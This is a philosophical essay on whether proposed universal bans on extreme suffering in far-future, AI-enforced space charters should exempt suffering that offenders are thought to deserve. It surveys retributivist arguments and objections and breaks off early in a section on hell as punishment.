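# Deserved Suffering and Universal Bans on Cruelty

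## The proposed ban on cruelty and the claim that some suffering is deserved

Retributivism is the view that people who do wrong deserve to suffer for it, even if their suffering benefits no one. An anti-cruelty rule is a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any being that can feel. Most legal systems include some version of both. Courts imprison people partly because they deserve it, and the same states outlaw torture. The two ideas rarely conflict as long as nobody in authority thinks criminals deserve torture or something equally bad.

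Several proposals from 2026 would require drafters to decide whether a universal ban on cruelty covers suffering that some people think is deserved. The proposals concern a far future in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) exists and humanity may be able to settle other stars. Settlements would live by their own laws, faiths and customs under a short list of universal rules, and each proposal's list includes some ban on extreme suffering. Suppose that one settlement convicts a camp commandant who tortured thousands of prisoners to death, and its citizens sincerely believe he deserves to suffer as his victims did. Either the ban protects him, or it has a desert exemption, meaning a provision or interpretation that excludes deserved suffering from the rule. Such an exemption could also apply to anyone else whom some settlement thinks equally wicked.

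### Three charter proposals

An essay on ideological fanaticism, published early in 2026, has the most exact wording. It discusses people who feel certain of a creed, hate those outside it and will use any means to make it prevail. The essay argues that as technology reduces disease and accidents, deliberate harm will make up a larger share of the remaining suffering, so the wishes of powerful people will matter more. Some of those people may want their enemies tormented. Advanced AI could let them do this with few resources, on a vast scale and perhaps forever, even if they controlled only about one per cent of the reachable universe.

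The writers argue that dividing up power does not remove the danger, because fanatics could do as they like at home if every group had full sovereignty, and could bargain with their votes if decisions were pooled. They therefore want a founding charter that takes precedence over any such arrangement. They think its most important provision would plausibly be "universal laws prohibiting deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being."

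Much of the essay concerns punishment. It lists retributive cruelty among the main dangers, with examples ranging from lingchi, the Chinese execution by slow slicing, to the Khmer Rouge's torture prison at Tuol Sleng, and includes a survey of attitudes to eternal punishment. However, the sentence that states the ban does not specify whether punishment is exempt, and its two footnotes do not address the question. The ban's purpose strongly suggests that punishment should not be exempt. The torturers the essay is concerned about believe that their victims deserve to suffer, so a ban that made an exception for that belief would fail in the very cases that prompted it.

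Still, two proposals in the footnotes could help a defender of harsh punishment. The first is to build on existing human-rights law, but the UN Convention against Torture excludes pain arising only from lawful sanctions. The second is to give the fanatics' values some protection too, so that outsiders should not, without very strong reasons, do things that fanatics find extremely bad, such as gratuitously burning holy books. A strict retributivist could reply that letting a mass murderer live out his days in comfort is extremely bad in the same sense. Preventing torture is surely a very strong reason to let him live that way, but readers have to make that judgement themselves.

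The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reaches the same subject from a different starting point. The scenario, subtitled *Plan A* and released in July 2026, is the forecasting group's recommendation for the coming years. In it, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040 and then use its help to plan the settlement of space. The space material is in an epilogue and a separate supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team kept it out of the main text for fear that passages on auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

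Under the plan, people receive claims to distant resources, which they can sell. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies, and mentions that the supplement also suggests distributing the resources gradually, with a tenth given out at once, a tenth after a century, and a tenth after a millennium. For punishment, the right to sell matters more than the timetable, since a buyer with strong views on what sinners deserve could acquire a great deal of territory and apply those views there. The epilogue provides for certain Universal Rights, and readers of the scenario sum up the limits on owners as "no slavery, no torture".

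Those four words include no definition and no exception for punishment. According to the supplement, superintelligent AI may have to think hard to find the exact bounds. Its open questions include what a negative experience is and whether there are "any mitigating factors", such as the experience being necessary for a strongly positive life. That example fits a marathon runner's pain, since the runner also gains, but not the torment of the commandant, which could count as deserved without improving his life. Still, it is one example attached to an open question, and a believer in desert would naturally propose the sufferer's guilt as another mitigating factor.

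One reader asked why AI wise enough to define torture would not also settle the rest of ethics before anybody negotiated a treaty. A respondent on the scenario's side agreed that handing such questions to the AIs is basically right, said the concrete rules were meant to make the outcome easier to picture, and admitted that AI may not become philosophically competent by default. The exchange bears on punishment because an AI may need a view on whether anyone can deserve agony before it can say whether deserved agony is torture. If so, defining torture would require taking a position in the dispute about retributivism.

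*A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) is mainly about enforcement. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The image comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people. Each probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI able to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founds. The AI would enforce a universal code with three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves as they wish.

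Forethought discusses punishment only as a response to aggressors and rogue civilisations, and argues that it would not work. News of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies, whose inhabitants would rather strengthen their own defences than avenge somebody else. Forethought therefore makes the case for a local enforcer that stops violations before they happen. It does not discuss whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

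Most cases fall outside the ban anyway, because it covers only "astronomical" suffering. Forethought describes the danger as suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and the agony of one commandant, or even ten thousand, is far less than that. On a plain reading, then, the nightwatchman would let a colony torture its convicts, because a penal code is part of self-government. Forethought wants the AI's own code to be narrow, and would probably oppose the whole scheme if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only that code. This ban covers much less than the one in the fanaticism essay, and an exemption for deserved suffering would matter only if punishment reached the scale of whole populations.

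### What retributivists claim

Desert is what a person merits because of what they did, regardless of whether giving it to them does good or harm. A judge who jails a burglar for a year because burglary merits it is thinking about desert, and would not shorten the sentence on learning that it deters nobody. If the judge instead wanted to deter other burglars or keep this one off the streets, the reason would be the sentence's consequences.

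Philosophers distinguish positive from negative retributivism. Positive retributivism is the view that wrongdoing is itself a reason to punish, because deserved punishment is good or required. It therefore gives a reason to want wrongdoers to suffer even when their suffering serves no other purpose. Negative retributivism is the view that desert only limits punishment, so that the innocent may not be punished and the guilty may not be punished more than they deserve. A negative retributivist needs some further purpose, such as public safety, before punishing anyone, and so has no reason to want suffering that serves no such purpose.

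Both views rely on proportionality, the requirement that the severity of a punishment match the seriousness of the wrong and the offender's blame. This requirement limits severity less than it seems to. Part of it is that worse crimes should receive harsher punishments, so murder should be punished more severely than theft. A country whose harshest penalty is twenty years in prison and a country whose harshest penalty is death by slow torture can both rank their crimes correctly, so ranking alone doesn't determine how harsh the top of the scale should be. The other part, matching the penalty to the wrong itself, can keep increasing severity as the wrong grows, for example from ten victims to a thousand. So far, severity has been limited mostly by the fact that an offender has only one body and one lifetime.

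The fanaticism essay observes that ordinary retributive feeling has two limits: most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want even those people to suffer extremely or permanently. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Negative retributivism is a limited remedy. It forbids punishing the innocent and punishing excessively, but it protects the innocent only as well as the punisher's idea of innocence allows. An inquisitor who regards heresy as the worst of crimes can burn heretics and believe that he has obeyed both restrictions.

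To say that the commandant deserves to suffer can mean any of three things:

- It is good that he suffers.
- Somebody may make him suffer.
- Somebody must make him suffer.

People often move from one of these claims to the next without the argument they need. Many believers in hell think it good that the wicked suffer there but would think it blasphemous for a human being to build such a place. A negative retributivist may hold that the commandant has forfeited his right not to be hurt, so that a court may hurt him to deter others, and still count his pain as bad in itself. One can also believe in a duty to punish without believing that punishment improves the world, much as one can think a promise binding when keeping it helps nobody. Only the step from "must" to "may" needs no further argument, because no one has a duty to do what is wrong. The fanaticism essay defines retributivism as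 the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is intrinsically good, which leaves open whether anyone may or must inflict it.

The three claims conflict with an anti-cruelty rule to different degrees. Someone who thinks the commandant's agony would be good can obey the rule and regret the good it prevents, just as people keep other rules even when breaking them would occasionally do some good. Someone who thinks a court may torture him loses a permission, and laws often take away permissions. Someone who thinks torturing him is a duty faces a more serious conflict, because obeying the rule means doing what they believe is wrong.

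Even a duty to inflict deserved suffering conflicts with the ban only if some people deserve more suffering than the ban allows. A retributivist who thinks that the worst people deserve life in an ordinary cell can comply with the ban. The conflict arises for extreme retributivists, who think that some people deserve unbearable or endless suffering and that someone should bring it about. The demand for an exemption therefore comes from the fairly small group of retributivists who believe in a duty to inflict suffering this severe, and perhaps also from those who think such suffering is good and that one should always produce what is good.

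### How the wording applies to a convict

The fanaticism essay's ban protects "any sentient being" and does not require innocence, so it covers the commandant by default. For the ban to allow his sentence, his judges would have to show that the sentence is not deliberate, not extreme or not involuntary. Under the rule in *AI 2040*, they would have to show that it is not torture.

People who defend deserved suffering have the most trouble with the word "deliberately" in the proposed ban. Prison for the sake of public safety makes people miserable, but a prison governor can honestly call the misery a side effect and try to reduce it. Judges who order agony for a man because they think he deserves it cannot say the same. If he felt nothing, their sentence would have failed, and they would look for another way to hurt him. Some retributivists hold that a wrongdoer deserves loss of liberty or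 public condemnation, and that suffering merely tends to come with it. Their punishments might not count as deliberately causing suffering, but using a device whose only function is to cause pain would.

"Extreme" is more open to interpretation. It could refer to how bad the pain is and how long it lasts. The sufferer's record is then irrelevant, and the same burn is as severe for a murderer as for a child. It could also mean more than the person deserves, in which case no proportionate punishment is extreme, however horrible. The first reading is the natural one for a charter meant to bind people who disagree about who deserves what. The second lets each settlement set the limit by its own view of the crime, which in effect exempts anyone who believes sincerely enough that the suffering is deserved.

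The essay probably uses the word "involuntary" to allow for other cases. Ascetics fast and whip themselves, patients accept painful treatment, and a charter that outlawed these would interfere with many lives. A convict who asks to suffer as penance might belong with them, provided he can change his mind. The commandant has not asked to suffer. His judges might argue that he chose his crimes knowing the penalty and so accepted it. This stretches the idea of consent a long way, since a person who runs a risk does not usually agree to what follows. The same argument would also make every published penalty voluntary, including burning for apostasy in a place where everyone knows the law.

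"Torture" is an older word than the others and has a legal history. In everyday speech it means causing someone terrible pain on purpose, which describes the commandant's sentence well. Legal definitions often add conditions about who acts and why. The treaty also excludes lawful sanctions, and if the drafters of a space charter simply copied that exclusion, the commandant's judges could easily argue that his sentence was not torture. A four-word rule is easy to remember and agree on, partly because people can each apply the definition they already have.

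### Three ways to exempt deserved suffering

A drafter could write the exemption into the ban: nobody may deliberately inflict extreme, involuntary suffering, except as proportionate punishment for a grave crime. An explicit clause may have other faults, but people can see it. Before they sign, they can ask which crimes are grave, who decides guilt, and what punishment is proportionate for the worst crimes, and they can vote against the clause. Neither the fanaticism essay's ban nor Forethought's three-item code has such a clause.

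A narrow definition can have the same effect and is harder to notice. The rule still reads "no torture", but an interpretive note defines torture as suffering without just cause, or "extreme" as out of proportion to the offence. Every signatory can then claim to support the ban. *AI 2040* is the most exposed of the three to this problem, because it postpones the definition while asking about mitigating factors. Whoever answers that question, human or AI, could create the exemption without changing the rule's wording.

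If a charter bans cruelty but doesn't mention sentencing, local rulers decide whether the ban covers punishment. People have long tended not to call punishment cruelty, so most rulers would not feel that they were evading the ban by exempting it. Forethought's proposal deliberately allows some local discretion, since it leaves everything below the astronomical threshold to the colonists. The essay's ban covers "any sentient being", which would make an exemption for punishment harder to defend, but a ruler who also controls the courts may not need to defend it to anyone.

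An AI enforcer could not leave a clause vague for decades, as can happen on Earth while governments and courts disagree about it. A nightwatchman with full control of a star system has to stop the commandant's torturers or let them carry on, so either its designers choose a reading of the ban before the probe leaves or the AI chooses one later. Forethought would let legitimate authorities revise the code after launch, for example by a vote of everyone to add a new prohibition. But Forethought also notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant settlements out of reach of any message from the centre. After that, a settlement keeps the last reading of the ban it received.

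## The offender who can do no more harm: the philosophical case for deserved suffering

Anyone who wants to exempt deserved suffering from a ban on cruelty needs a reason to think that people can deserve to suffer. The best-known argument that they can starts with an imaginary offender who has become harmless, so punishing him would benefit no one.

### The island cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a rapist who, because of a later illness, is physically unable to rape again. He has enough money to live without crime. He spends his days relaxing on a tropical island but regularly reports to a prison, where a crew films him in prison clothes. The public therefore believes he is serving his sentence, which deters anyone tempted to imitate him, and nobody will ever find out the truth.

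Because of his illness and money, society has no need to lock him up or reform him, and the films deter other people as well as a real sentence would. Many readers still feel that he ought to be punished. The entry's wording of that feeling has become stronger over the years. The original text asks whether there is still "some reason to want him to be punished". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's November 2026 revision makes the reader the judge who could send him to the island, and says that many people find that sentence unjust. This matters because a better reason not to punish can easily outweigh some reason to punish, while most people think an injustice needs a very good excuse.

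The encyclopedia cites the American legal philosopher Michael Moore for the case, but his version starts from a real Alaskan conviction for rape and robbery and doesn't involve an island. Moore then supposes that an accident has dulled the offender's sexual desires, that the offender has inherited a fortune, and that the state can pretend to punish him without anyone finding out.

Both cases are based on one in Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant holds that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and they do not share his guilt by letting him go. Since their society is about to end, they have no future public order to protect. But if freed, Kant's murderer might kill again elsewhere, a possibility that the details of Moore's case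 remove.

The argument from these cases to positive retributivism has five steps:

1. The offender ought to be punished, even on these facts.
2. On these facts, punishing him would not prevent crime, reform him or reassure the public.
3. So the reason to punish him is not a benefit of that kind.
4. The best remaining explanation is that he deserves it.
5. Ordinary offenders deserve punishment in the same way, so their desert is also a reason to punish them, whatever other benefits punishment brings.

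Step 4 is the weakest. The stipulations rule out deterrence and public safety, but other explanations for readers' objections remain. The judge in the island case is deceiving the public, and the victim in particular, which is objectionable whatever the offender deserves. Readers may also doubt that the secret is safe, and still worry about deterrence without noticing. And the offender gets a holiday that most law-abiding people could not afford. Probably far fewer readers would object if he lived in a small flat under his own name and everyone knew what he had done.

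Even if all five steps succeed, they establish very little about how severe the punishment should be. The cases compare punishment with a life on the beach, so they show at most that the offender should be worse off than that. Many people who object to the island would be satisfied with a few years in an ordinary prison, which needs no exemption from a ban on cruelty.

### Moore on guilt and anger

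Moore's theory is much stronger than "some reason". He holds that it is good in itself when the guilty get what they deserve, that an offender's desert is enough to justify punishing him, and that society has a duty to punish. But he does not treat this duty as absolute. He writes that retributivists "are not monomaniacal about the achieving of retributive justice", and he accepts that the costs of punishment or constitutional liberties can outweigh the duty.

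Moore defends the theory by how well it fits people's judgements about particular cases, so he must show that those judgements are trustworthy as well as common. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that the wish to punish came from a poisonous resentment, and Moore lists cruelty, sadism and envy among its possible ingredients. If people want the rapist taken off his island because they enjoy hurting someone they are allowed to hate, their reaction is poor evidence about justice.

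Moore answers by imagining that he has committed a horrible violent crime himself. He hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment. Such guilt looks much more respectable than a spectator's anger, because no one suspects the guilty person of sadism towards somebody else. Moore then argues that it would be "elitist and condescending" to judge other offenders by a gentler standard than one's own.

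Moore's argument is clever, but critics have found several problems with it. Antony Duff and Leo Zaibert point out that a person may properly do things to herself that others may not do to her. A man who fasts for a month out of remorse has not given his neighbours permission to starve him. Douglas Husak asks why the guilt is not enough, since it already hurts. Moore may also be describing how a law-abiding professor imagines guilt, which may differ from how murderers experience it. Nietzsche would add that such guilt is a kind of sickness. Husak's question is the most awkward for anyone who wants an exemption, because a truly remorseful offender may suffer terribly without anyone hurting him.

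Moore also relies on anger. *The Retributive Sentiments* (2020), whose title refers to moralised anger, resentment and indignation, suggests that many philosophers favour retribution because these emotions are central to their accounts of morality. Moore's most powerful example comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An eight-year-old boy accidentally hurts a nobleman's dog. The nobleman locks him up overnight and in the morning sets his whole pack of dogs on him. They tear the boy to pieces in front of his mother. Ivan asks his gentle brother Alyosha whether to shoot the nobleman. "Shoot him!" says Alyosha, and most readers feel the same. Moore takes this feeling as evidence of a moral fact, much as seeing a chair is evidence that a chair is there.

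Brian Rosebury (2011), in *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*, shares Alyosha's reaction but denies that it proves this much. Moore moves from a claim about what the nobleman did, that he is responsible for the boy's death, to a claim about what other people should do, that the state should make him suffer. This step needs two more premises: that responsible criminals deserve affliction, and that the state ought to inflict it. Rosebury doubts that emotion can support them. If Alyosha's anger is basically a desire to have the nobleman shot, it is evidence only of that desire, and if it is basically a belief that the nobleman did wrong, it repeats a judgement that everyone in the dispute already accepts.

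A lynch mob is also angry and just as certain, so as a safeguard Moore counts an emotion as evidence only when it is virtuous to feel it. But people disagree about which feelings are virtuous. Clark's *Against Retribution* says Moore thinks that sympathy for offenders from terrible backgrounds is a "moral hallucination". Clark thinks the sympathy responds to real causes of crime that lie outside the criminal. Moore's safeguard cannot settle this disagreement, because each side will regard its own feeling as the virtuous one.

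### Whether wrongdoers deserve suffering or something else

In *Rehabilitating Retributivism*, Mitchell Berman (2012) holds that a wrongdoer deserves to have her life go less well than it otherwise would have, in proportion to her blame, and to understand why. He rejects the answer many retributivists give, that wrongdoers simply deserve "to suffer." Pain can make her life go less well, but so can losing her freedom or seeing her plans fail.

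Berman asks critics to compare worlds in which people who behave well generally have better lives with worlds in which well-being is spread at random. Anyone who thinks the first kind is even slightly better, for that reason alone, accepts something close to his premise. He admits he has only sketched the case. His view does explain the island intuition neatly, since the rapist's life is going at least as well as it would have without the crime. Confining him would correct that without any need to inflict physical pain.

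Comparing an offender's life with how it would otherwise have gone also avoids a problem about luck. If a murderer deserved some fixed level of misery, a man with a wretched childhood might have suffered most of it before he killed anyone, while a man who had always been happy would need much harsher treatment to reach the same level. On Berman's account, each offender loses something relative to the life he would have had.

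Zaibert defends the older answer, that suffering itself has value when the person deserves it. H. L. A. Hart, the leading English legal philosopher of the last century, called this idea "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy", because it seems to turn two evils, wickedness and pain, into something good. Zaibert replies with the idea of an organic whole, whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Pleasure is usually good, but a man's pleasure at watching torture makes the scene worse. If adding something good can make a situation worse, adding something bad might make one better. The example shows that values don't always simply add up, but it doesn't settle whether wickedness and suffering combine in the way Zaibert thinks. The argument gives people who feel no inclination to punish the harmless offender little reason to change their minds.

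### Kagan's desert curves

The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, draws graphs of how good it is for people to be at various levels of well-being, given what they deserve. He begins with a factory explosion that leaves Amos and Boris in pain. Boris caused it in order to hurt Amos. If there is only one dose of painkiller, nearly everyone would give it to Amos. If there are two, Kagan's "moderates" would give Boris the second, because they think nobody deserves to suffer. His "retributivists" think it would be better to leave Boris in pain if he is vicious enough.

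One might represent the retributivist's view with a multiplier on well-being that is 1 for an innocent person, perhaps 0.8 for someone slightly at fault, and −0.3 for someone very wicked. But a negative multiplier has the absurd result that the best outcome would be for the wicked man to suffer infinitely, because each extra unit of his suffering makes things 0.3 units better, without limit. Kagan says that even retributivists will reject this, because at some point the wicked man is suffering enough.

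He therefore replaces the straight line with a mountain whose peak marks what the person deserves. From the standpoint of desert, the value of the outcome falls on both sides of the peak. If an offender deserves a level of −20, moving him from −10 to −20 improves the outcome, and moving him on to −30 makes it worse.

The two sides need not be equally steep. Kagan argues that if someone must be worse off than they deserve, it is better for that person to be a sinner than a saint, and that if someone must be better off than they deserve, it is better for that person to be the saint. For very wicked people, then, too much suffering should reduce desert value less than too little does. The table gives illustrative figures, with 0 for an offender who gets exactly what he deserves. In the middle column, each unit of too much or too little suffering lowers the value by 1. In the right-hand column,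 each unit of too little suffering lowers it by 1.5, and each unit of too much lowers it by 0.5.

| Offender's well-being | Desert value, equal slopes | Desert value, tilted slopes |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −15 |
| −20 (deserved) | 0 | 0 |
| −30 | −10 | −5 |
| −40 | −20 | −10 |
| −50 | −30 | −15 |

With tilted slopes, giving this man two and a half times the suffering he deserves is no worse than giving him half. A judge who cared only about desert and wasn't sure how much suffering the man deserved would do best to err towards cruelty. Many retributivists would object that punishing even a very wicked person too much is a worse injustice than punishing him too little. Kagan thinks the sides of the mountain probably get steeper further from the peak, which would make extreme excess worse than these figures make it.

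Kagan's graphs show only desert. Pain may still be bad in itself, so an outcome can improve on his scale while getting worse overall. He also leaves open whether giving people what they deserve is positively good or merely removes something bad. If it merely removes something bad, then at −20 nothing is wrong as far as desert goes, but nothing is good about the offender's suffering either.

On Kagan's main reading, a negative number means a life that is worse than nothing overall, which is a high bar for deserving to suffer. Someone who thinks a murderer deserves thirty dull years in prison, in a life that remains worth living, would put the peak above zero and count as a moderate. Extreme retributivists place some peaks far below zero. Kagan allows that others may prefer to measure the size of the punishment, in which case ordinary prison would count as negative.

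The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Geometry of Desert*, Kagan's later book on the same subject, suggests that what people deserve is more realistically a range than an exact point. It also questions whether moving closer to the peak is always an improvement. West German courts gave some highly culpable Nazi criminals very light sentences. On the graph, these sentences were better than no punishment, but the reviewer thinks they may have been worse, because a mockery of justice lets everyone treat the matter as settled.

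### Objections to deserved suffering

Victor Tadros, a British philosopher of criminal law, has criticised retributivism on several grounds, including its use of thought experiments. Retributivists often compare two worlds that are identical except that Hitler lives happily after his crimes in one and suffers for them in the other. Most people prefer the world in which he suffers. Tadros suggests that they really value his recognising that he did wrong, and that the pain this normally causes is a by-product. Or they may be thinking of cases in which someone has to be harmed, and the harm should fall on the person who chose to risk it.

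Berman replies with a different example, which compares two worlds. In one, the wrongdoer knows that he did wrong but manages not to feel bad about it by remembering the Nietzsche he read at college. In the other, he knows it and is in anguish. People who still prefer the second world seem to want more than recognition of the wrong. Tadros could answer that a man who remembers murdering millions and feels fine has not really grasped what he did. Berman's example seems to work only if someone can understand such a wrong without feeling bad about it.

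Tadros's central objection is that it is barbaric to think anyone's suffering could be good in itself. T. M. Scanlon, the Harvard moral philosopher, calls the idea "morally repugnant". The encyclopedia replies that this objection does not apply to many retributivists. Some, such as Leora Dahan Katz, believe in a duty to punish without believing that suffering improves the world. Others, like Berman, do not think that people deserve suffering as such. Dahan Katz's *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution* argues that retribution and concern for human welfare may even rest on the same moral basis. These replies defend retributivism well, but they are much less use to someone who wants permission to torture, because they give up the claim that agony is the aim of justice.

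Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), denies that anyone could deserve to suffer or even to be less happy. He allows that people may be indignant at wrongdoers, and may want them to understand what they did even though understanding would make them feel terrible. He compares this to wanting people to grieve when someone they love has died. We may want this because grief is the right response to their loss, without wishing them harm. Parfit thinks that ill will towards wrongdoers is never justified. On this view, one could want the camp commandant to be horrified by his life and still want things to go well for him. Many people will find it very hard to accept wanting things to go well for him, which is some evidence that they believe in desert, and perhaps also that they are angry.

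Parfit's reason concerns free will, and Derk Pereboom has the best-known version of the argument. He imagines neuroscientists who control a man's reasoning from moment to moment so that he decides to commit a murder. The man does not seem to deserve blame. Pereboom's next three cases move closer to ordinary life. In the second, the neuroscientists program the man at birth and then leave him alone. In the third, a strict upbringing gives him the same character. In the fourth, his character results from ordinary causes that began long before his birth. In every case the man acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, but factors beyond his control determine what he does. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make the man deserve to suffer in one and not in the other, so he concludes that nobody deserves to suffer.

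Defenders of desert usually reply that responsibility depends on whether a person can weigh reasons and choose. Most adults can, but small children and people with certain disorders can't, and the law makes roughly the same distinction. Some defenders accept that the programmed man is responsible despite his odd history if he has these abilities. It is easier to accept that a man whom scientists designed to be cruel deserves mild blame, such as resentment, than that he deserves torture, such as being burned.

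In *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021), Gregg Caruso builds an alternative on similar doubts about free will. Authorities may quarantine the carrier of a dangerous disease without blaming him, as long as they harm him no more than necessary, and Caruso would treat dangerous criminals in much the same way. This approach gives no ground for detaining the rapist in the island case, because he is no longer dangerous, but it doesn't justify giving him a holiday at public expense either. Retributivists see the lack of any ground for detention as a reason to reject the theory. It is no problem for an anti-cruelty rule, since quarantine never requires inflicting agony.

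If Pereboom and Caruso are right, an exemption for deserved suffering would apply to no one. Even the possibility that they are right seems to matter more as punishments get worse, and Adam Kolber has developed this idea into an argument from moral uncertainty.

### From desert to an exemption

Even if these objections fail and wrongdoers do deserve punishment, what they deserve depends on what punishment is supposed to accomplish. All punishment is meant to be a burden. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains, a government would be glad to collect taxes without burdening anyone, but a punishment that burdened no one would fail to serve its purpose. It does not follow that the burden has to be severe pain.

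On several retributive theories, torture would add nothing to punishment or would defeat its purpose. Herbert Morris thought that a criminal takes an unfair advantage by ignoring restraints that everyone else accepts, and that punishment takes the advantage back. Fines and confinement can do that. Duff thinks punishment should communicate censure and bring the offender to repent, with hard treatment to keep his mind on what he did, but a man in agony can think only about his agony. Other philosophers hold that wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty, which also requires the ability to reflect, and torture would obstruct that.

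Jean Hampton's theory comes closer to justifying torture. She argued that a criminal behaves like the victim's lord, and that punishment must humble him to show that the two are equals. Torture would humble the commandant, but it would also make his punishers his lords, so it would be a poor way to show equality.

People who think the worst offenders deserve to suffer often point out that proportionality protects offenders from excess. It does protect each individual offender, since every one of Kagan's mountains has a peak. But Kagan puts worse people's peaks further down and says almost nothing about how far down they go. If one murder deserved −20 and the scale were strictly proportional, a thousand murders would deserve −20,000. A retributivist can say that the scale levels off, but then the limit comes from a judgement about how badly anyone may be treated, not from proportionality.

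The old rule of an eye for an eye has a similar weakness. According to the Stanford entry, it began as a limit on revenge, forbidding people to take more than they had lost. But it still permits them to take as much, so although it allows only mild punishment for a thief, it allows the commandant to be tortured.

*The Lex Talionis the Purgative Rationale and the Death Penalty* describes an argument that retributivism does not prescribe any particular level or type of punishment, because the principles meant to set its severity are too indeterminate. On this argument, nobody can show that justice either requires the commandant's agony or rules it out, and the lack of a requirement weakens the case for an exemption. Some retributivists do think the worst crimes deserve torture. Stephen Kershnar has defended that position at book length, and some religious writers have defended endless punishment.

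Most retributivists who reject torture therefore add a limit of another kind. Kant, who insisted on hanging the last murderer, also condemned punishments that dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man or having dogs tear him apart. He would have executed Dostoevsky's nobleman but forbidden anyone to set dogs on him, as the nobleman did to the boy. Jeffrie Murphy, another retributivist, argued that torture addresses only the animal part of a person, the part that feels pain, and so does not treat him as a responsible human being. This argument fits well with retributivism, because people who say they punish out of respect for the offender as someone who chose his actions have trouble explaining why they should then torture him.

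Dahan Katz thinks that a duty to punish comes with moral limits that do not depend on desert, and with a duty to mitigate retributive practices. Moore reaches a weaker version of the same result by weighing retribution against other considerations. If liberty or cost can outweigh retribution, so can a ban that protects everyone from torturers. Weighing is less reliable than a fixed limit, though, because a settlement that gave retribution very high value could let it outweigh the ban.

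That an offender deserves to suffer also does not by itself show that anyone may make him suffer. David Dolinko imagines a father who leaves nearly everything to a worthless son and a pittance to a loving one. The loving son deserves at least half, but nobody may take the money from his brother to give it to him. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* makes the related point that if "just" means "what the wrongdoer deserves", a just punishment may still be morally wrong. A defender of punishment can reply that the commandant differs from the worthless son because committing the crime forfeits the right not to be punished. The defender then has to explain why the forfeiture extends to torture and does not stop at liberty or life.

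In *On Political Morality and the Conditions for Warranted Self-Respect*, the Cambridge legal philosopher Matthew Kramer (2017) shows that even a willingness to kill need not lead to torture. Kramer rejects the standard arguments for the death penalty but defends it for a very small number of offenders. His rationale, which he calls purgative, is that some crimes are so monstrous that the criminal's continued life defiles the community that sustains it. He gives the example of a woman whose tormentor murdered her family, feels no remorse, and now needs a transfusion that only she can supply. Kramer thinks she would debase herself by giving him her blood. He uses the comparison with some caution, granting that letting someone die differs from killing him and that officials are not in her position.

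If a prisoner's continued life defiles others, which one can doubt, his death ends the problem, and hours of agony beforehand would add nothing. Kramer also holds that torture to obtain information is never permissible, and he bases both positions on the conditions under which people can properly respect themselves. He forbids an interrogator to torture even a guilty prisoner to save lives. The commandant's judges would also have a guilty prisoner, but no lives to save. They could answer that justice gives them a reason the interrogator lacks, but they would have to show that it is a stronger reason than saving innocent people.

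## Hell as just punishment in religious thought

Hell is the most widespread version of the idea that some people deserve suffering without end. Christianity has about 2.4 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion, and the scriptures of both describe a place where God punishes the wicked. Theologians have argued for centuries over whether such a punishment could be just, so most of the claims an extreme retributivist might make about the camp commandant have already been attacked and defended at length. They have also had to decide whether humans may carry out any of the punishment.

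### The traditional Christian doctrine

The American philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig divides the traditional doctrine of hell into four theses, and a Christian can reject one while keeping the others. *The Evolution of Retribution*, an article on punishment and the wrath of God, quotes all four. The table lists them in simpler words.

| Thesis | What it means | Christians who reject it |
|---|---|---|
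| Punishment | Hell exists to punish people whose earthly lives warrant it | Those who think hell respects the choice of people who refuse God |
| No escape | Nobody in hell can possibly get out | Those who think people in hell can still repent |
| Anti-universalism | Some people will go to hell | Universalists, who think God will eventually save everyone |
| Eternal existence | People in hell stay conscious | Annihilationists, who think the lost cease to exist |

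Christians disagree about what hell is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, Augustine (354–430) expected a literal lake of fire, where God would work a miracle so that bodies burned forever without being consumed. He defended this punishment solely on the ground that the damned deserve it, and did not claim that it would reform anyone, deter anyone or protect the innocent. Other Christians read the fire as a metaphor for despair and self-hatred. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell*, some of them do so because they think physical torment would make God a sadist.

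The Bible supports several views of hell. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that people who neglected the needy will go into "eternal punishment", and the Book of Revelation describes everlasting torment in a lake of fire. But the Gospel image of the undying worm and the unquenchable fire comes from Isaiah, where they consume dead bodies, which presumably feel nothing. In 553 a church council condemned the teaching that God will reconcile everyone to himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this committed the church to a permanent division between the saved and the lost, but not, strictly speaking, to everlasting conscious torment.

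### The argument from an infinite offence

Even the commandant committed a finite number of crimes. If he tortured ten thousand prisoners for a year each, then after ten thousand years of the same treatment he would have suffered as much as all of them together. Defenders of everlasting punishment usually justify continuing it beyond that point by counting God among the victims.

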